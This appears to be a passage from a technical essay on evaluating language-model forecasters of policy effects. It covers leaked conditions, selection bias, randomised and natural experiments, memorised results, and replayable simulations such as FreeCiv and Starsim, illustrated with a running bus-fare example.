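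The model gets no direct feedback on branches that never happen. If a city cut fares, the model must infer what would have happened without the cut from similar cities that didn't cut theirs. If no city in the data has made buses free, it must extrapolate from smaller cuts or rely on what it learned before this training. The masked items are not scored, so they can't show how accurate these estimates are.

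A builder could estimate the missing outcome and use it as a label. *No Note Is an Island* (2026), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking on the Chinese platform Weibo, uses a regression on data from before each policy to project what activity would have been without it. It labels actual activity as stable if it is within 20% of the projection, and otherwise as an increase or a decrease. The study uses these labels to test models. They would be weak training labels because the 40 questions come from only five policies and the researchers chose the 20% threshold after seeing how it divided the cases. A model trained on them would also learn any errors the regression introduced.

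### What goes wrong, and how it shows

**The condition leaks later news.** A question writer working from an article about the vote might write "if the council cuts fares by 18% after the fuel protests". The protests took place after the cutoff, and they suggest that more people will ride buses. Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in ordinary questions made from news. One data set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, and they estimated that over 90% of the set was too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered its yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy.

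The builder can test conditions in a similar way, by giving a model only the two conditions, with no evidence, and asking which one happened. If the model beats a rule that always picks the more common decision, the wording contains clues to the answer. Those clues spoil the joint question. Knowing which branch happened doesn't help with a masked forecast, which assumes its branch anyway, but the same clues often hint at the outcome too.

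**The writer picks only decisions that made headlines.** Among 100 cities in the bus example, 24 cut fares and 13.6 of those see ridership grow. If newspapers cover every success but only a third of the other cuts, growth follows 80% of the cuts in the training data instead of 57%. A proper score can't correct this, since 80% is the right answer for the cases the model sees. The builder can find the fault by comparing the training items with a complete record, such as every agenda from a sample of councils. The training items will include a larger share of proposals that passed, or a larger share of successes among those that passed.

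**The model ignores the condition.** The reward barely penalizes this when the action has a modest effect. Suppose councils without a fuel spike decided by coin toss, and the model gave 25% for both branches instead of the correct 30% and 20%. Its average Brier loss would rise by only 0.0025, and it would take about 1,200 resolved cases for the difference to reach two standard errors. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that any forecaster that ignores the action has an error it can't remove, and that this error grows with the action's effect on the outcome.

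Jiang and Wang propose two baselines, one that is given only the history and one that is given only the action. A model that beats the first has benefited from the condition. It must also beat the second, because otherwise it may have learned only that fare cuts help on average, not when they help. Near-identical branches may mean that the condition doesn't matter, which is how FutureSearch advises customers to read them, or that the model is ignoring it. To tell which, the builder can add a condition that has to matter, such as the city shutting half its bus routes. If the forecast hardly changes, the model isn't using the condition.

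**The model overreacts to the condition.** A model may treat any sentence beginning with "suppose" as a sign that something big is coming. A placebo, meaning a condition that carries no news, can test for this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used one to test Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about a computer strategy game. The model's Brier loss was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a placebo and 0.360 when the condition was a real change of government. Conditional wording alone therefore doesn't explain the higher loss, but the model may have overreacted to the change or the questions may have become harder. For fares, a suitable placebo is "suppose the council meets on Tuesday as planned". Overreaction to real conditions shows up as poor calibration in the branch that happened. For example, among cities that cut fares and to which the model gave a 50% chance of growth,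 fewer than half will see growth.

**A few cases dominate the reward.** In the bus example, fare cuts without a fuel spike are 8% of the cases, but they carry 40% of the weight if the builder weights both branches. About a quarter of training steps with 16 questions would contain none of these cases, and the rest would depend heavily on one or two. The log score makes this worse because its large losses are multiplied by the weights. *Future-as-Label* limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the loss at 6.9, but a weight of 10 raises that cap to 69. The builder should track the effective sample size in each step, then retrain without the heaviest 1% of cases. If the forecasts change much, the model has learned from those few cases.

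### Holding out unusual conditions

A random sample of past items mostly tests whether the model can forecast what follows ordinary decisions, but a council needs the forecaster most when it is considering something unusual. The builder should therefore hold out whole types of decision for testing, such as free travel or cuts of more than a third. Every question about the same vote must be on the same side of the split, and the test votes should come after the training votes.

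*On the Capability Separation* goes further and recommends choosing histories and actions independently, so that the actions people usually take in a situation don't dominate the test. The builder can't do this with real decisions, because only the chosen action has an outcome. Testing on decisions that surprised forecasters is a partial substitute, but a surprising vote often means that the council knew something that wasn't in the evidence. Opus 5 made this inference about a sudden pause on AI training. A model can do well on surprising votes by guessing the hidden reason and still be wrong about what the policy does.

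Good scores on held-out cases don't guarantee good decisions either. Jiang and Wang cite a 2014 study of educational games by Mandel and colleagues, in which forecasts of learners' responses improved on held-out data but the teaching policy chosen with them performed worse. The average score can improve because the model gets better at cases where the choice was already clear, even as it gets worse at close calls.

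## Real policies and experiments whose effects are known

When a council votes on a policy, only one branch happens, so a model trained on past votes gets no feedback on the difference between the two. A randomised trial runs both branches at the same time on different people, as the virus laboratory trial with novices did, so the builder can grade the forecast for each branch and for the difference between them. Social scientists have published hundreds of such trials, along with studies of policies decided by something close to chance.

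### How chance labels the gap

In the bus example, ridership grew after 57% of fare cuts and 22% of decisions to keep fares, because councils cut fares more often when fuel prices spiked. Suppose 1,000 cities decide by coin toss, and about 500 cut fares. Fuel prices spike in about 100 cities in each group, since the toss has nothing to do with fuel. Ridership grows in 190 of the cities that cut fares (38%) and 140 of those that keep them (28%). These percentages are the two interventional conditionals. Unlike inverse-probability weighting, a coin toss also balances common causes that nobody has thought of.

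Governments rarely set fares at random, but some of their decisions are close to random, and researchers call these natural experiments. A city with 10,000 applicants for 5,000 cheap passes may allocate them by lottery. Councils that passed a fare cut by one vote probably resemble councils that rejected one by one vote, so comparing them approximates a trial. This method, which compares cases just either side of a cut-off, is called regression discontinuity. Difference-in-differences compares the change in ridership in cities that cut fares with the change in cities that didn't. It is accurate only if ridership in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and a fuel shock that hits one group harder breaks that assumption. It gives weaker labels than regression discontinuity but is more common. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 744 published policy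 studies, of which 283 use difference-in-differences and 120 use regression discontinuity.

Every label of this kind is an estimate with a margin of error. With 500 cities in each group, the standard error of the gap between the groups is 3 points. If the true gap is 10 points, a forecaster who predicts it correctly has an expected squared error of 9, all from noise in the estimate, and one who predicts no effect has an expected squared error of 10² + 9 = 109. With 20 cities in each group, the standard error is 15 points and the expected squared errors are 225 and 325. The correct forecaster still does better on average, but the other would score better in more than a third of trials of that size.

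### Writing the question without the answer

The safest source for a question is a pre-registration, the plan researchers publish before they run a trial. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gives language models these plans and grades their forecasts against results that came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. A plan has no result to leak, and it lists every outcome the researchers meant to measure, while a finished paper tends to lead with an outcome that changed. Plans also cover trials that found no effect. Trials whose results are never published are still left out.

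For a pass lottery, the item might read:

> A city will hold a lottery among 10,000 adults who applied for half-price bus passes and give the 5,000 winners a pass valid for a year. The attached plan describes the applicants and current fares. In the last three months of the year, how many bus trips a week will (a) the average winner and (b) the average non-winner make?

Both answers will be known, so the builder can grade (a), (b) and the difference between them. To get probabilities, the builder can ask how likely the difference is to exceed a threshold, which should come from the plan, such as the number of extra trips that would justify the cost. The builder should check the model's cutoff against the date the result first became public. Economists often circulate a draft years before a journal prints it, so the economics study linked each registration to the earliest public results it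 could find.

Language models can help build the answer key, but people have to check it. One paper in InterveneBench uses regression discontinuity to estimate that government support for rural grocery shops raised their chance of survival by 15% to 20%. The automated pipeline missed that estimate in the paper's tables, and human experts had to add it.

Models also cannot yet reliably design the comparison themselves. InterveneBench gives a model a description of a policy, has it propose a way to measure the effect, and scores the proposed method, comparison group and variables against those of the published study. GPT-5.1 had the highest score of any single model, 0.578 out of 1, and chose the same type of method as the published study 49.3% of the time. Using it in a system of several cooperating agents raised the score to 0.665. The benchmark does not test estimates of the effect's size,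 so a high score would mean that a model could help produce labels but would not measure how well it forecasts.

### Ranking treatments is easier than sizing them

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, made this line of work popular. They gathered 70 pre-registered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They prompted GPT-4 to respond to each version of the experimental text in the role of many different Americans, and took the difference in responses between versions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

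GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size, according to Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study when it appeared in *Nature*. The correlation doesn't reveal this error because it stays the same if every prediction doubles. Bickley also notes that averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts beat using either alone. A council could use such a model to choose between two leaflets about the bus service, but it couldn't use the raw predictions to decide whether fares from the extra passengers would cover the cost of the leaflets. Halving every prediction wouldn't reliably fix the problem, because later tests found that errors vary too much between models, and between kinds of outcome, for a single correction.

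Those tests also showed that a model can imitate people's answers well and still misjudge what changes them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each participant's beliefs, support for policies and environmental action on scales of 0 to 100. The models were off by 24 to 26 points on individual answers, close to the 23 to 24 points for two ordinary regressions. On the effects of the interventions, the models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4.

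Li and Ji chose the prompt whose predictions best matched individual participants, using only participants who had received no intervention, as a developer without trial results would have to. Compared with the basic prompt, the chosen prompt increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

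Action was the hardest outcome to predict throughout. The correlation between beliefs about the climate and action was only 0.11 among the human participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers, which means the model overstated how closely the two are linked. Riding the bus is also an action, so a model with this tendency would probably overestimate how much a campaign that improves people's opinion of buses would raise ridership. The models in this study are old and small, and stronger ones may have less of this problem, but their survey answers alone wouldn't establish that.

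### Training on experiments

One remedy is to train models on experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. On studies left out of training, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the same model's before this training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. These gains are in matching answers, which Li and Ji found to be a weak guide to how well a model predicts effects.

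*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested predicted effects directly on two trials that tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination. One randomised villages in rural Ghana, the other individuals in Sweden, and both checked vaccinations against official records. The paper trained four open-weights models in three ways: on 87,680 records from related vaccination trials and surveys, on a pilot (a random 20% of the trial), or on the records and then the pilot. It kept 60% of each trial for testing.

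Models trained only on related trials predicted badly. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the people set aside for testing, but the four models predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

Training on the pilot brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but it didn't teach the models what the interventions did. The table gives the typical error on treatment effects in percentage points, for models trained only on the pilot and for two forecasts that need no language model:

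| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any intervention | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Upper limit of the error that chance alone would produce | 3.5 | 14.3 |

Every forecast is within the range of chance, so the trials don't distinguish a model that has learned the effects from one that has learned nothing. Batistoni and colleagues found that the models mostly copied the pilot's results. The Ghana pilot had only ten or eleven villages per group. The estimated effect of the larger cash payment on vaccination was a drop of 6.9 points in the pilot and a rise of 11.2 points in the rest of the trial.

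The same models predicted quite well which Swedes would get vaccinated. Their squared error was 15% to 17% lower than that of a forecast giving everyone in a group the same probability, though a regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did equally well. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that an effect of 5 percentage points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002, so a model can score very well on individuals even if it fails to predict the effect. A builder with trial data should therefore score the predicted difference between branches separately, and compare that score with the score of a forecast of no effect.

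### Results the model may have read

Batistoni and colleagues found a probable case of memorisation. GPT-4o, without any extra training, estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, the same figure as in the published paper. In the part of the trial kept for testing, the effect was 4.7. A model that was predicting the effect rather than recalling it would have had no particular reason to give the published figure. Any builder who holds back part of a finished trial can run this check, but it works only when the two figures differ noticeably. Models also don't always memorise results in their training data. OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the Swedish result, although the trial was in its public training data.

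Memorisation matters most for tests on famous policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published policy effects, with five prompts and ten runs per prompt, for a total of 8,000 answers. The models were right 98.7% of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a minimum wage rise reduced employment. On questions with three possible answers (increase, decrease or no significant change), they were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-5.2 did far better than the other models, with 96.3% correct overall.

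Averaged over all prompts, models were about as accurate on three-way questions about counter-intuitive effects (69%) as on those about obvious ones (68%), although the study's main claim is that models do worse when an effect runs against intuition. A difference appeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy by 27 points on obvious effects and 14 on counter-intuitive ones. The hardest cases also fit the claim. Models were right 39% of the time about a daycare centre's fines for late pick-up, which made parents later, and 38% of the time about laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns, which raised violent crime. When a prompt included an invented consensus of analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on the three-way questions fell to 34%, no better than guessing. That result is more worrying for anyone who gives a forecaster a file of evidence.

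All 40 studies date from 2020 or earlier, and the selection favoured ones prominent enough to be in the models' training data. Accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a study, which the paper presents as evidence that the models weren't just recalling results. With only 40 cases, all of them well known, that test could easily miss a real relationship. GPT-5.2's 96% may be mostly recall, and these cases can't show how well it would do on a policy from next year.

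Results published after a model's training cutoff are a better test. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 was still accurate on studies that had not been published when its training data ended. The economics study built from pre-registrations concludes that forecasts are good enough to inform policy and research, and that more capable models seem to do better. It also asks what is gained from experiments that only modestly change what a forecast already implied. But the newest models have the fewest results after their cutoffs, so there is the least evidence about the models people would actually use. InterveneBench keeps 74 studies from 2025 as a separate test set, but this gives weaker protection against memorization because drafts of many of them were probably online earlier.

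### Interventions nobody has tried

Decision makers usually ask about the effects of something new, and AI laboratories can easily test new changes because they run thousands of experiments on their own systems. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,653 records of changes to how AI models are trained or run, from nine research settings. Each record gives the change and its improvement over a fixed baseline. Because the experimenter makes the change, the result is an interventional label.

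The team put these records in the prompt, without training a model on them, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much an unseen change would gain. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains. The two simple statistical methods used the same records.

| Source of the records | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
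| The same setting | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Other settings | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The rows cover different settings, so only the gains are comparable. The gain was 0.27 with records from the same setting and 0.10 with records from elsewhere. Predicted effect sizes improved less than rankings. With records from elsewhere, the average error fell by about 7%, but it rose in one of the five settings.

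The simple methods did poorly in new settings because they applied effects seen elsewhere without accounting for what was already in place. In one setting, the nearest-neighbour method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, would help, since similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the starting point already used Muon, and the variant made results worse by 0.036 on the test's scale. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that they would get worse by 0.035. Predicting the effect of a fare cut in a city whose fares are already low raises the same difficulty.

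Wang and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts led to better choices. They had the model choose three of sixteen changes and measured the loss from missing the best one. Records from the same setting reduced that loss by 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%. A council's forecaster should be tested the same way wherever the effects of several options are known.

### From trials to a national policy

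National policies rarely have a control group, so researchers usually check whether a model reproduces what happened after the policy that was adopted. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for COVID-19 in France. Each week, GPT-4o mini received the policies in force, the state of the epidemic and pre-pandemic diaries of people's contacts, and selected which contacts each person would keep. A standard epidemic model then used those contacts to calculate hospital admissions, which were included in the next week's prompt.

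Without information about future policy, the system made its largest errors when the second lockdown fell within the forecast period. When it was given the policies France adopted, its admissions forecasts were off by an average of 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four. The team then estimated that admissions over four weeks would have been 45.8% higher without the lockdown. They acknowledge that accurate forecasts under the adopted policy don't establish that this estimate is accurate.

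The team's own data support that caution. They fitted the epidemic model to past admissions and let it rescale overall contact levels from period to period. A version that assumed people had never changed their contacts still came within about 2% of total admissions, because the rescaling absorbed the effect of the lockdowns. A model can therefore match what happened without capturing what the policy did. The team also hid the dates and the name of the disease, and found that revealing them made little difference. Memory may have played no part, or a feverish respiratory illness with national lockdowns may have been easy to recognise anyway.

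Good results on trials are better evidence than this, but they transfer only partly to a one-off national policy. A lottery for 5,000 bus passes measures how people respond to a lower price, but a national fare cut would also crowd the buses, strain city budgets and provoke the rail company. Trials also cover only measures that researchers can repeat and randomise, which excludes a pause on AI training. Wang and colleagues' method lost more than half of its gain when applied in a different AI research setting, and those settings are far more alike than a trial and a national reform.

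If a model accurately forecasts the results of unpublished trials, that should therefore raise our trust in its predictions of the direction of people's immediate response to a policy a good deal, in its predictions of the size of that response somewhat less, and in its predictions of how governments, markets and rivals will react very little. Failure on trials is more informative than success, because if a model can't beat a forecast of no effect for a vaccination payment, there is no reason to believe its forecasts about a national subsidy.

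The French system suggests how to use this in practice, because it separated the guess about behaviour from the calculations based on it. A builder advising a government on fares could test the language model's estimate of how passengers respond to price against results from pass lotteries, then calculate crowding and revenue with an ordinary transport model. The rail company's response would still be a guess, and the forecast should show how much of the predicted effect depends on it.

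## Testing in simulated worlds that can be replayed

A computer simulation can run both branches of a decision on the same world, whereas a randomised trial runs them on different people, and nobody can run a trial on a whole national economy. The simulation's builder saves a snapshot of the simulated world at some moment and gives the forecaster a written report of its state. She then replays the world from the snapshot many times with new random numbers, both with X and without X. In each branch, the share of replays in which Y happens closely estimates the true probability of Y.

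Suppose the bus city is a simulation in which fuel prices have a 20% chance of spiking after the snapshot. If the builder lets the simulated council decide for itself, it cuts fares in about 240 of 1,000 replays, and ridership grows in 136 of those, so P(Y|X) is 57%. If she makes the council cut fares in all 1,000 replays, ridership grows in about 380, so P(Y|do X) is 38%. If she makes it keep fares unchanged, ridership grows in about 280. She can grade a forecast for any of these branches without weights, a lottery or a list of confounders.

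### Scoring against the true probability

For a true probability q and a forecast f, the expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (f − q)², as the first section showed. Replays reveal q, so the builder can subtract q(1 − q), the loss that even a perfect forecaster incurs. That leaves the excess score, (f − q)², which is zero only when f = q.

For the council's question about cutting fares, q is 0.38, so a forecast of 57% has an excess score of 0.19², or 0.036, and a forecast of 38% has an excess score of zero. If a builder saw only one outcome and ridership grew, which would happen 38% of the time, the builder would prefer the 57% forecast because it would lose 0.185 and the correct forecast would lose 0.384. With 1,000 replays, the standard error of q is about 1.5 points, so one simulated city is enough for a comparison that would take about 210 real cities deciding by coin toss whether to cut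 fares.

### Rerunning history in Civilization

IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, tried this with human forecasters in a programme called FOCUS. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*, the agency invited comments on a draft call for proposals in October 2017 and planned to start the programme in July 2018. FOCUS studied counterfactual forecasts, which are claims about what would have happened in different circumstances. For example, an analyst might conclude that double-checking an assumption would have prevented a failure. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* argued that hardly any research had measured how accurate these claims are.

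One of the simulations was the strategy game Civilization V. Tetlock, whose team took part, described the method in a June 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. AI players competed, and forecasters read a "world report" on the whole game, then forecast how it would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. IARPA barred machine learning and hid the game's code. The teams could study correlations in the games but, much like real analysts, could not run the alternative histories themselves.

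In *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (Conversations with Tyler, 2020), Tetlock said that some people who knew the game well forecast poorly, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. This was an early impression, and the programme still had a fifth round to come. IARPA reports that hundreds of people made forecasts and that the programme helped analysts learn from the past. Its summary includes no accuracy figures, so it offers little evidence about which methods worked.

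### ForecastBench-Sim

In November 2026 Lee and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published a full version of ForecastBench-Sim, which tests 24 language models in three simulators:

| Simulator | What it simulates | Snapshots | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | A city with no mayor, from the open-source release of SimCity | 15 cities, at two dates each | Rare events |
| FreeCiv | Five computer-run civilisations competing for territory | 8 games, at turn 60 | Observational conditionals |
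| Starsim | A disease spreading among 5,000 people | 4 epidemics, at day 20 | Interventional conditionals |

Each snapshot was replayed 1,000 times. The models saw only a text report and did no research of their own. A model's average score across all the tasks closely followed its general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

The Micropolis results matter for questions about disasters because every model overestimated the probability of rare events. On questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error also depended on how Lee and colleagues asked the question. They scored these forecasts with an excess version of the log score. Eight of the 24 models did worse than the base rate, the average frequency of the same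 event in other cities.

### Revealed facts in FreeCiv

In FreeCiv, a model first answered a question such as whether one civilisation would have more cities than another at turn 150. It then received one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and answered again. The correct second answer is P(Y|X), the share of replays with fact X in which outcome Y happened. Lee and colleagues used 400 pairs of questions and facts, and each fact held in at least 100 replays.

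| Forecast | Mean excess score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the base rate. In the 185 pairs where the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the new forecasts were on average no closer to the truth than the old ones, because the models moved them by the wrong amount.

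Nearly all of the 0.119 error, however, came from the models' first forecasts rather than from updating, since they would have scored about 0.117 if they had kept those forecasts after the fact arrived. On ordinary FreeCiv questions, the models' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The forecasts were also too low on average. One likely reason is that the report stops at turn 60, before most growth and conquest in FreeCiv happens. The other games show this growth directly.

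A correct update can worsen a forecast's score if the starting point was poor. Suppose a fact lowers the true probability from 60% to 50%, and a model correctly lowers its forecast by the same 10 points, from 20% to 10%. Measured against the new true probability, its excess score rises from 0.09 to 0.16. This may help explain why the models did worst on the simplest facts. When the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, such as a civilisation's number of cities, updating raised the excess score by 0.053. On the other 344 pairs, it lowered the score by 0.006. A test of updating should therefore also compare the change in the forecast with the change in the true probability.

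### Vaccination in Starsim

The Starsim report gives the disease's parameters and the number of infections up to day 20. Models forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 and by day 60, with five percentiles for each forecast. For the interventional version, Lee and colleagues added one sentence stating that a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. The vaccine cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.

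They scored the answers with the continuous ranked probability score, which combines the Brier losses for every possible threshold, such as more than 500 infections, and then subtracted the score of a perfect forecast. They ranked 23 of the 24 models because one left some questions unanswered. All 23 beat a baseline that ignores the vaccine. That baseline scored 2.86, where lower is better, and the models averaged 1.08 at 25% coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 0.34 at 90%.

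The models seem to have done far better here than in FreeCiv, but the baselines make the gap look larger than it is. Without a vaccine, each early case infects between 1.8 and 3.9 other people, depending on the simulated epidemic. With 90% coverage, those figures fall by 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, to between 0.26 and 0.57, and the epidemic dies out. A forecast that ignores the vaccine is then badly wrong and easy to beat. In FreeCiv, the fact changed the true probability by less than 3 points in 174 of the 400 pairs, so a forecaster lost little by ignoring it in those pairs.

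The FreeCiv baseline also drew on seven other games, which the models hadn't seen. For Starsim, Lee and colleagues built a comparably strong baseline by solving the standard epidemic equations using only numbers from the report. Only 7 of the 24 models beat it on the questions without a vaccine. So most models did worse than a well-informed baseline in both simulators.

Part of the difference probably reflects skill. The Starsim report states the rules, and textbooks explain how to apply them. In FreeCiv, a model has to guess how computer-run civilisations behave. It also has to infer unseen facts from revealed ones. For example, a civilisation that has lost three cities was probably weak already. An intervention doesn't require this inference. This is encouraging for policy questions, though few real policies come with an accurate statement of how they work.

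### Placebo conditions

Simulated worlds are well suited to tests with placebos, the no-news conditions described earlier, because the true probability is exactly the same with or without the placebo. Any consistent change in the forecast is therefore an error.

The placebo test of Claude Opus 4.5 came from the June 2026 pilot of ForecastBench-Sim, in which Lee and colleagues edited a saved FreeCiv game and compared nine models' forecasts with what happened next. One edit turned a civilisation into a republic, and the other, the placebo, added 500 gold to its treasury. The placebo barely changed Opus 4.5's Brier loss. After the change to a republic, its loss was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% on every question. The pilot scored each question against a single continuation of the game, so luck may account for some of that loss.

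The November version adds two checks of the same kind. On 100 of the pairs, Lee and colleagues told the model that the game had continued and there was no new information, which would show whether the model changes its answer just because it is asked again. In 36 of the 400 pairs, the revealed fact concerned civilisations that the question wasn't about. Builders who use these checks should also repeat the original question several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

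### Settings that the record doesn't contain

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well forecasters predict the effects of changes, including those outside the range they have seen, such as free travel when a council has only tried a 10% fare cut. It adds effects of known size to data from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each of 37,665 tasks, the forecaster sees a history in which one or more settings were changed several times, then forecasts the result of another change. That change either repeats an earlier one or goes beyond the range in the history.

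The scores below show how much each forecaster reduced the error compared with simply repeating the last observed value:

| Forecaster | Change like one in the history | Change beyond the range in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every forecaster did much worse on unfamiliar changes. The language models did best, but their advantage shrank when several settings changed together. Both language models scored 75% with one unfamiliar setting. With five, Opus 4.8 scored 19% and Gemini 15%, while t0-gamma, a specialised model for numerical series, scored 27%. Opus 4.8's score on unfamiliar changes rose from 24% to 58% as the history included more past changes.

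A policy that combines free travel, new routes and higher parking charges would therefore be hard to forecast even with perfect data. Real data are harder to learn from than the data in WhatIf-Bench, where the changes in the history were interventions, so the forecaster could read their effects directly from the history, and every setting it saw mattered. Ashok and colleagues leave confounded and misleading settings to future work.

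### Accurate forecasts that lead to bad choices

A forecaster can be accurate about what happened, accurate about the effect of a decision, or good at identifying the best option. These skills can come apart. Suppose the council can keep fares, cut all of them or cut only off-peak fares, and the true chances of ridership growth are 28%, 38% and 36%. Here are three made-up forecasters:

| Forecaster | Keep | Cut all | Cut off-peak | Error if the council keeps fares | Average error on the two effects | Option with the highest forecast |
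|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 28% | 29% | 0 points | 8.5 points | Cut off-peak |
| B | 24% | 33% | 34% | 4 points | 1.5 points | Cut off-peak |
| C | 38% | 44% | 42% | 10 points | 4 points | Cut all |

If the council keeps fares, A looks best because its forecast for that branch is accurate and nobody can check the forecasts for the other branches. B is much better at estimating what the cuts would do. Only C ranks the best option first, though its forecasts for the individual branches are the least accurate overall. They are all too high, but this shared error doesn't change the ranking.

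Simulators can measure how often this happens. *ActTime* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight forecasting methods, including its own, in simulations of a building's energy use, traffic signals, a greenhouse and a warehouse's stock. None was a language model. The methods learned only from what followed the actions that were taken, as a model trained on past votes would. The team then used the simulators to find out what other actions would have led to.

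For each pair of methods, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the method that was better at one task was also better at the next. The order reversed in 17.8% of comparisons between accuracy in predicting what happened and accuracy in predicting effects, and in 28.4% of comparisons between accuracy in predicting effects and accuracy in ranking the options. Chance would produce 50%. For the building, the order reversed between predicting effects and ranking options in 41.3% of comparisons, so accuracy in predicting effects there was a weak guide to which method would choose well.

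In the traffic simulation, for example, ActTime chose better signal plans than an existing method, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, even though it predicted the effects of changing the signals less accurately. ActTime's prediction error was 0.48, compared with 0.42 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. ActTime's normalised regret, a measure of how much worse its choices were than the best available ones, was 0.022, compared with 0.030.

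Zhou and colleagues also removed the information about actions from ActTime. Its error on what happened became about four times as large, its error on effects six times and its regret sixteen times. A test that scores only forecasts of what happened would therefore understate how much worse a model does when it ignores the decision. In ForecastBench-Sim, even the Starsim test scores the number of infections after vaccination, not the number the vaccine prevents, and neither the FreeCiv nor the Starsim test includes a choice between actions. A builder who has replays can score forecasts, estimates of effects and choices with little extra work, and should pick a model for a council by the quality of its choices.

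### How far to trust a simulated score

The true probability in a replay depends on everything in the saved world, but the forecaster sees only the report. Suppose two simulated cities have identical reports, but hidden details give one a 70% chance of ridership growth and the other a 30% chance. The best forecast for both is 50%, which has an excess score of 0.04 in each city. The FreeCiv report contains no map and doesn't say which technologies the civilisations are researching, so some of the models' excess loss was unavoidable. Missing information can't account for all of it, because models also lost to the epidemic equations, which used only the report.

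The November tests also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where possible, to limit costs. More reasoning might have improved their scores. In WhatIf-Bench, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its overall score from 58% to 70%. The Starsim results rest on only 24 questions about four epidemics, which is enough to show that models respond sensibly to a vaccine but leaves their ranking uncertain.

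The worlds are also much simpler than a country. Tetlock argued that in Civilization V, as in the real world, many causes affect each other, early events constrain later ones, and chance plays a part. But its civilisations follow programmed rules, as they do in FreeCiv, and can't invent a new kind of response to a policy. Models' training data probably also includes text about these games. Lee and colleagues suggest changing or hiding some of a simulator's rules, which would test whether a model can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

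There is some evidence that faults found in simulation also occur in real forecasts. At 150 turns ahead in FreeCiv, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25%. Lee and colleagues then had 28 models forecast measles cases in American states from records for 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. In both cases, the models underestimated how high a growing quantity might go. Simulation can therefore help diagnose faults, but one shared fault doesn't establish that models that score well in simulation will forecast well elsewhere.

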